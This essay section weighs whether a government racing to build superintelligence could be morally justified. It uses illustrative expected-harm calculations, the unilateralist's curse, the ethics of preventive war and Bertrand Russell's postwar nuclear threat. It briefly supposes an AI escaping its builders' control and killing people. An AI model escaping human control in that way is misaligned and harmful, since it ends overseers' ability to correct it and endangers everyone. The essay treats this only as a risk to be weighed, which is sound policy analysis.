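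## Whether racing could be morally justified

People with no say over a monopoly on superintelligence would bear most of the risk of a race for it. About 96 per cent of the world's population lives outside the United States, and an AI that escaped American control could kill them as easily as it could kill Americans. A race could therefore be morally wrong even if it served the American government's interests.

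### Counting everyone

In the example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States accepts a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence to avoid a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and either lose control or dominate. That makes sense for a government that considers domination as bad as extinction.

Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, argued that states that care about their own survival should care about human extinction, since no state would outlive humanity. Katzke and Futerman use the example to reply that a state may think another threat to its survival is more likely. They add that, from humanity's perspective, human survival matters more than American security. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme version of that view when he discussed the chance that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He thought it "better to accept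 the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

A moral comparison has to separate extinction from Chinese rule. Suppose that China has the same 10 per cent chance of losing control. The 20 per cent then consists of a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese rule. Let extinction cost the world 1, Chinese rule r and American rule w, and suppose that nothing bad happens if neither country builds superintelligence. Racing then costs

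0.10 + 0.90w,

and abstaining costs

0.02 + 0.18r.

These numbers are only illustrative. Even if American rule did the world no harm, racing would be better only if Chinese rule were more than about 44 per cent as bad as extinction. The table shows how bad American rule could be before racing became the worse choice.

| Cost of Chinese rule, compared with extinction | Highest acceptable cost of American rule |
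|---|---|
| 40% | None: racing is worse even if American rule costs nothing |
| 50% | 1% |
| 60% | 3% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 100% | 11% |

The limits are strict because racing leads to American rule 90 per cent of the time, while abstaining leads to Chinese rule only 18 per cent of the time. If Chinese rule is 60 per cent as bad as extinction, racing is justified only if American rule is at most about a twentieth as bad as Chinese rule. Haste makes the limits stricter still. If it raised the American risk of losing control from 10 to 15 per cent, Chinese rule would have to be at least 72 per cent as bad as extinction, even if American rule were harmless.

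How bad Chinese rule would be depends partly on whose lives count. About 1.4 billion people already live under the Chinese Communist Party, and hardly any of them would rather be dead. Someone who counts only people alive today might therefore put r well below 0.44, although a party with superintelligence could treat conquered foreigners much worse than it treats its citizens now. For someone who also counts future generations, the answer depends mainly on how long Chinese rule would last. Fifty years of dictatorship would be terrible but leave most of the future intact, whereas a permanent dictatorship might be nearly as bad as extinction. The moral case for racing therefore relies heavily on Aschenbrenner's fear that a ruler with an obedient robotic army could stay in power permanently.

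American rule might also do the world good. If that good were 5 per cent as large as the harm of extinction, racing would be worthwhile whenever Chinese rule was more than about 19 per cent as bad as extinction. But a Chinese superintelligence could cure diseases too, and so could one that somebody built later and more carefully. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note the argument that, other things being equal, it is better to have such benefits sooner. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Even if superintelligence could save them all, delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points (60 million out of 8 billion).

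### Lesser evils and worse rivals

Many people think it is permissible to do something normally forbidden to prevent something much worse. But few would let a person endanger bystanders for a slight improvement in the expected result. If racing had to halve the expected harm to be justified, the expected harm of abstaining would have to be at least 0.20. Chinese rule would then have to be as bad as extinction, even if American rule were harmless.

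Advocates of racing can object that 20 per cent is too low. "If we don't build it, someone worse will" is a strong argument when it is true. If China were certain to build superintelligence and as likely as the United States to lose control of it, racing would be better whenever American rule was less bad than Chinese rule. The argument weakens quickly as China becomes less likely to build it. If Chinese rule is 60 per cent as bad as extinction and American rule 20 per cent as bad, racing is better only if China has more than about a 44 per cent chance of building superintelligence when the United States abstains.

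People can also badly misjudge how much worse a rival would be. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce a chain reaction and a huge explosion. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount that he first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he had concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. His reasoning was sound if his estimates were accurate, but fear of Germany made it hard to judge them calmly.

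Chinese officials can make the same argument, and may sincerely think that an American monopoly would be worse than a Chinese one. If each government races because it expects the other to, each will be right that the other is racing but partly responsible for it, and together they may create a danger that neither would have created alone.

### Duties to citizens

A government has special duties to its own people. In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) allow a government to give limited priority to its own nation, as long as it respects everyone's basic rights. They reject the view, held by some writers, that a leader's supreme moral obligation is to serve the national interest.

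Giving Americans limited priority makes little difference to the 10 and 20 per cent example. Suppose that Americans lose nothing under American rule and that Chinese rule would be 60 per cent as bad as extinction for everyone. If every person counts equally, racing can be justified only if American rule harms each foreigner at most 3.2 per cent as much as extinction would. That limit rises to only 4.4 per cent if each American counts as much as ten foreigners, and to 16 per cent if each counts as much as a hundred. Priority matters more if Chinese rule would be much worse for Americans than for others, which is possible, since the Chinese government would have more to fear from them.

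Self-defence is a separate argument, because it allows harming an attacker even when the attacker has more to lose. But China has not attacked the United States by doing AI research, and most of the people an uncontrolled American superintelligence would kill are bystanders with no part in any Chinese threat. A defender may endanger bystanders only if the danger is small compared with the harm it prevents. China could also claim self-defence against an American bid for a monopoly, probably with more reason than the United States has now, since some Americans have openly called for military dominance.

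### Risks that nobody agreed to

Governments often expose foreigners to risks without asking them. Aircraft can crash in countries they fly over, and an accident at a nuclear power station can spread radiation across borders. People usually accept this because the risks are tiny, most countries impose similar ones, and survivors can get compensation. A race to superintelligence with a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction would impose a far larger risk on everyone on Earth, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

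But requiring everyone's actual consent would rule out too much. Eight billion people will never all agree to any policy, including abstaining, which exposes them to a 2 per cent risk of extinction and an 18 per cent risk of Chinese rule. A more useful question is who could reasonably accept the race. Someone in Taiwan who would lose a great deal under Chinese rule might. But a Nigerian who thought rule by either country would be equally bad would be worse off under the race, no matter how bad that rule was, because the race makes both extinction and foreign rule five times as likely. Many people's views are probably closer to the Nigerian's.

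Even American voters might not get to consent. Katzke and Futerman point out that a racing state would have to build superintelligence quickly, secretly and without public input. They argue that this undermines the moral authority to race that the United States would claim as a democracy. A legislature could approve a race in general terms, as it does secret weapons programmes, but voters who didn't know about the risk of losing control would hardly have agreed to that risk.

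### Living under a kind ruler

The philosopher Philip Pettit would see a wrong in American rule even if it were so gentle that foreigners barely noticed it. He thinks people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never uses it. He calls this domination. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten, but has to hope that the master's mood doesn't change. Countries under a monopolist would be in a similar position, because they couldn't enforce any promise it made to them.

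If domination is bad in itself, w can't be zero. That makes the limit of 3 per cent hard to meet, because a permanent loss of self-government for most of humanity could easily exceed it. Racing produces a dominant state five times as often as abstaining does, so the wrong of domination counts five times as heavily against racing, even though a Chinese monopoly would dominate everyone too.

Domination also comes in degrees. Small countries already live with powerful neighbours that could ruin them, and few people think this makes their independence worthless. A monopolist could reduce this wrong by giving outsiders real power over its decisions, for example through votes and physical control of some data centres. Promises of generosity wouldn't reduce it, because outsiders would still depend on the monopolist's goodwill.

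### When the least cautious judge decides

Governments could make the wrong choice even if they all cared only about the common good. To illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries, each able to cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but one disagrees and goes ahead. Because any country can act alone, the most optimistic one makes the decision for all of them.

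In their model, each country's estimate equals the true value of the project plus a random error. Suppose that the true value is −1, so that the project does harm, and that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One country acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With N countries, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.841^N,

which is about 50 per cent for four countries and 97 per cent for twenty. No country has to be biased for this to happen. By the same logic, the state most eager to race is likely to be one that has underestimated the danger or overestimated how well it would rule.

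The model applies only partly to superintelligence, because it assumes that the project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out, while advocates of racing care a great deal about who does it. American officials who decide that China shouldn't build superintelligence aren't judging whether the United States should. But the risk of losing control depends less on which country builds it, so a government that estimates this risk to be much lower than others do should doubt its own estimate.

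Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Countries can share their evidence and reasoning, defer to a vote or an institution even when they disagree with it, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, a country should act only if its estimate of the benefit is above 0.54 when two countries can act, and above 1 when four can. Demanding a larger benefit suits rivals because they can do it without talking to each other. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, stresses that agents who correct for the problem needn't suffer from it. Few governments in a race seem likely to make that correction.

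Another problem is deciding who should vote. If only the states able to build superintelligence could vote, those that had rushed to gain that ability would decide for everyone they endangered. Bostrom and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of giving a vote to everybody affected. They also note that when a good project needs everyone's agreement, one member can wrongly block it. A global pause has this weakness, because one overconfident government can end it.

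One objection, made in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that much of human progress came from people who ignored their peers. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. They suggest that we may remember such people's successes better than their failures, and that in the past a strong pressure to conform may have held back too many good ideas. The failures also used to be survivable. The rabbits that Thomas Austin released in Australia in 1859 did enormous damage to farmland, but the country survived.

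### Force against countries that have attacked nobody

A monopolist would have to stop other countries from building superintelligence, by force if necessary. This force would usually be preventive. Like most authorities, Buchanan and Keohane read international law as forbidding preventive force unless the UN Security Council authorises it.

McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, gives two reasons why waiting for an armed attack could seem reasonable in the past. War is usually disastrous for everyone involved, and a country could often defend itself after the first attack, so it lost little by trying diplomacy until then. Superintelligence may remove the second reason, because if another state's superintelligence could disarm everyone within days, a country might have nothing left to defend itself with. This is the best argument for preventive force in this case, and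 stronger than the argument for attacking a country that might someday invade.

Other reasons for the ban remain. In a 2004 article on preventive war, discussed in Shue (2005), the philosopher David Luban argues that the ban's main purpose is to prevent wars, not to protect sovereignty. If every state could attack threats that hadn't yet matured, wars would become too frequent. Luban would allow an exception for serious threats from rogue states under certain conditions. A monopolist would need a much wider exception, because it would have to stop peaceful democracies as well. Shue asks whether a policy of striking first makes the world safer or more dangerous for the United States. A monopolist should ask the same question, since countries that expect an attack have more reason to hide their work or strike first.

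McMahan's central moral worry is about the people a preventive attack would kill. Defensive killing is easiest to justify against someone responsible for a wrongful threat. Before an attack, most soldiers on the other side have done nothing to bring one about, and may not know that their leaders are considering it. In *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, McMahan argues that the political scientist Michael Doyle, who proposed rules for preventive war, largely overlooked an important moral constraint on killing such people. The constraint would apply even more strongly to a raid on an AI laboratory, because its engineers may only want to cure diseases and its guards may not know what the computers are doing.

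An engineer who builds something that might kill everyone imposes a serious risk on others, however good the motive. If a project had a high chance of causing extinction and its government refused to stop it, sabotage or even a bombing raid could be justified. But this reasoning applies to any reckless project, whoever runs it, so a state that has accepted a 10 per cent risk of extinction to win a race can't consistently bomb another country for accepting the same risk. Nor could the state justify bombing a safe project merely because that project would end its monopoly.

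Buchanan and Keohane think preventive force could be justified, but only within institutions that hold states accountable. A government that wanted to attack would have to present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial review afterwards. If the review found that its claims were false or its force disproportionate, it would face penalties. States that had blocked a justified attack could also be penalized. If the Council refused, the government could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules. Strong states could put money in escrow before attacking to ensure that they would pay any penalties.

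The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows why evidence matters. The United States said it invaded mainly to destroy weapons of mass destruction, but Buchanan and Keohane noted that after nine months it had not shown that there were any. AI projects would be easier to misjudge, because a forbidden training run can look like an ordinary one. Waiting would provide better evidence but might leave less chance to act. Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by 1939 Germany was harder to stop.

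This kind of accountability would probably fail against a monopolist. Penalties work on a state that needs trade, allies or money, and a state with a lasting monopoly might need none of them. Other countries would have to get some control over its computers and weapons before it gained the monopoly, because they couldn't impose that control afterwards.

### Bertrand Russell's threat

The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that Russell, normally a pacifist, wanted to attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons before it became too strong. But to bring about a world government, he usually proposed threatening the Soviet Union first and going to war only if the threat failed.

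Russell opposed most wars but thought a few were necessary. After Hiroshima, he expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb and a far worse war to follow. On 1 September 1945 he wrote to a friend, Gamel Brenan, that the world could be saved only if America went to war with Russia within two years and established a world empire, but that he "should not dream of advocating" this. Seven weeks later he published a different plan, in which the United States and its allies would form a confederation with control of the most powerful weapons and invite the Soviet Union to join. If it refused after having time to think, he wrote, war would be justified, and an excuse for one "would not be difficult to find".

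Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, identifies four conditions that Russell set for such a war:

- A state had refused to join the world government, and peaceful persuasion had failed.
- The war would be winnable without exhausting the winners.
- The world government would be democratic.
- The purpose would be a system in which wars were less likely.

These conditions are stricter than those in the usual case for a monopoly on superintelligence. Russell wanted the United States to give up some sovereignty too, and his proposal would have let the Soviet Union keep its socialist economy. A state racing for a national monopoly, by contrast, asks others to accept limits that it won't accept itself.

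Perkins finds that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly expected the Soviets to give in. In December 1947 he told a London audience that an alliance could say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you", and that he was inclined to think Russia would agree. Two months earlier, in a lecture in Amsterdam, he had described the alternative of a war after Russia had a stock of atomic bombs. According to the news report *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes*, he said Russian troops would occupy the western part of the continent, America would bomb it, and Russia would bomb Britain.

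Russell grew more pessimistic in 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. In March he recommended the threat but gave no opinion on whether it would work. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, that he didn't think the Russians would yield without war. He thought war would be worthwhile even if western Europe were "lost to civilization for centuries". In November, after a talk at Westminster School in London, he said that if Russian aggression continued, the West could fight before Russia had the bomb, fight afterwards, or submit. He dismissed submission and plainly preferred the first option.

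Scholars disagree about what to call this. Perkins considers it a conditional form of preventive war. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, calls it a threat meant to prevent war, unlike the immediate bombing of the Soviets that the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly wanted. The distinction matters morally because nobody is killed if the threat works. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that it can be right to threaten something that would be wrong to do. But if the other side refuses, a government that has threatened war has to fight or back down, and Russell said in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

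Russell's later accounts were confused. In 1948 he accurately denied that he had urged immediate war, and in 1951 he admitted that he had hoped threats would make the Russians accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he dismissed the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war as a communist invention. After Marseille published the letter in 1954, he said he had forgotten his earlier view, which is hard to believe because he had stated it so often. When the BBC asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." In his autobiography he still maintained that threatening war in 1948 might have avoided the evils of the Cold War, although he had dropped the policy once both sides had hydrogen bombs.

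The absence of a nuclear war since then doesn't prove that Russell was wrong. Suppose the threat had an even chance of working, an early war would have killed 20 million people, and a later one would have killed a billion. The expected death toll from making the threat would then have been 10 million. Leaving the Soviet Union alone would have had a higher expected toll if the chance of a later war was above 1 per cent, and the Cold War may well have been more dangerous than that.

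These invented numbers make the threat look better than it was. The American arsenal was still small in 1948, so a war would probably have been long and hard to win. After winning, the allies would also have had to police a ruined and hostile country for decades. George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union patiently, warned in 1947 that threats could make it too damaging for its leaders to back down. Blitz criticises Russell for never publicly answering Kennan.

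Russell's worst mistake was to underestimate the chances of a peaceful outcome. In April 1948 he ranked a stable division of the world between the two blocs as the best outcome, ahead of an early American victory, but thought such a division unlikely. He considered a Russian return to capitalism so improbable that he didn't rank it. The world then stayed divided for about forty years without a war between the superpowers, until Soviet communism collapsed. People who now say that the United States must win the race to superintelligence or submit to China may be overlooking similar possibilities.

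The American government reached a different conclusion from Russell's. Perkins notes that between 1946 and 1950 the Pentagon drew up secret plans for surprise nuclear attacks. But NSC-68, the main statement of American Cold War strategy, rejected preventive war in April 1950. Blitz quotes its warning that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" and that victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the conflict of ideas. A state that used force to keep superintelligence from every other country would face the same problem, since it would have to persuade the countries it attacked that it was protecting them.

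### What a justified race would require

Writers on the ethics of war usually require that force be necessary, proportionate and likely to succeed. Racing puts bystanders at risk in a similar way to war and may lead to force later, so the same conditions are a sensible test of whether it is justified. The test should also require accountability, because a successful racer would be very hard to restrain.

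| Condition | What a racing state would have to show |
|---|---|
| Necessity | The danger would almost certainly arise if it held back, and it had seriously offered a verified joint pause |
| Proportionality | For everyone affected, the race would prevent much more harm than it risked, including harm from the state's own rule |
| Likely success | It would probably win, keep control of its AI and hold the monopoly for as long as the danger lasted |
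| Accountability | Outsiders could check its claims beforehand and restrain it afterwards |

Offering a joint pause matters because a rival's refusal would be evidence that the state making the offer couldn't avoid the danger peacefully. The November talks between Trump and Xi produced no limit on who may build superintelligence. A government that hasn't tried hard to negotiate such a limit can't yet claim that it has to race.

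Proportionality also limits how the state could use a monopoly. It could stop projects likely to cause a catastrophe, preferably by sabotage that killed nobody, but it couldn't justify destroying another country's economy to prevent a remote risk. It would have to give up the monopoly once defences made wider ownership safe.

The chance of success depends on how easily superintelligence spreads. In the 10 and 20 per cent example, suppose that if the racing state keeps control of its AI, it has only an even chance of a monopoly. Otherwise superintelligence spreads, which is a fifth as bad as extinction. If extinction counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm of racing is then 0.19, even if American rule is harmless. If restraint would have prevented the spread, Chinese rule must be about 94 per cent as bad as extinction for racing to be better. But if superintelligence would have spread anyway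 whenever China didn't build it first, that spread adds 0.16 to the expected harm of abstaining, and racing is better even if Chinese rule is only 6 per cent as bad as extinction.

The best moral case for racing is that superintelligence will spread disastrously unless someone gets a monopoly, and that the racing state has a real chance of preventing this. As in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the concern is more about the spread itself than about China. The case fails if a joint pause or better defences could contain the spread at lower risk, or if the racing state's discoveries leak and make superintelligence spread sooner.

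Accountability would have to start before anyone knew who had won. Foreign inspectors would need to see the state's safety tests, and other governments would need some physical means of shutting its project down. An outside body would also have to judge whether the state had met the other conditions, since a government that wants to race is a poor judge of its own case. Inspectors could leak secrets. Setting up the outside body might take years, so the state would have to start that work while it still had time to spare.
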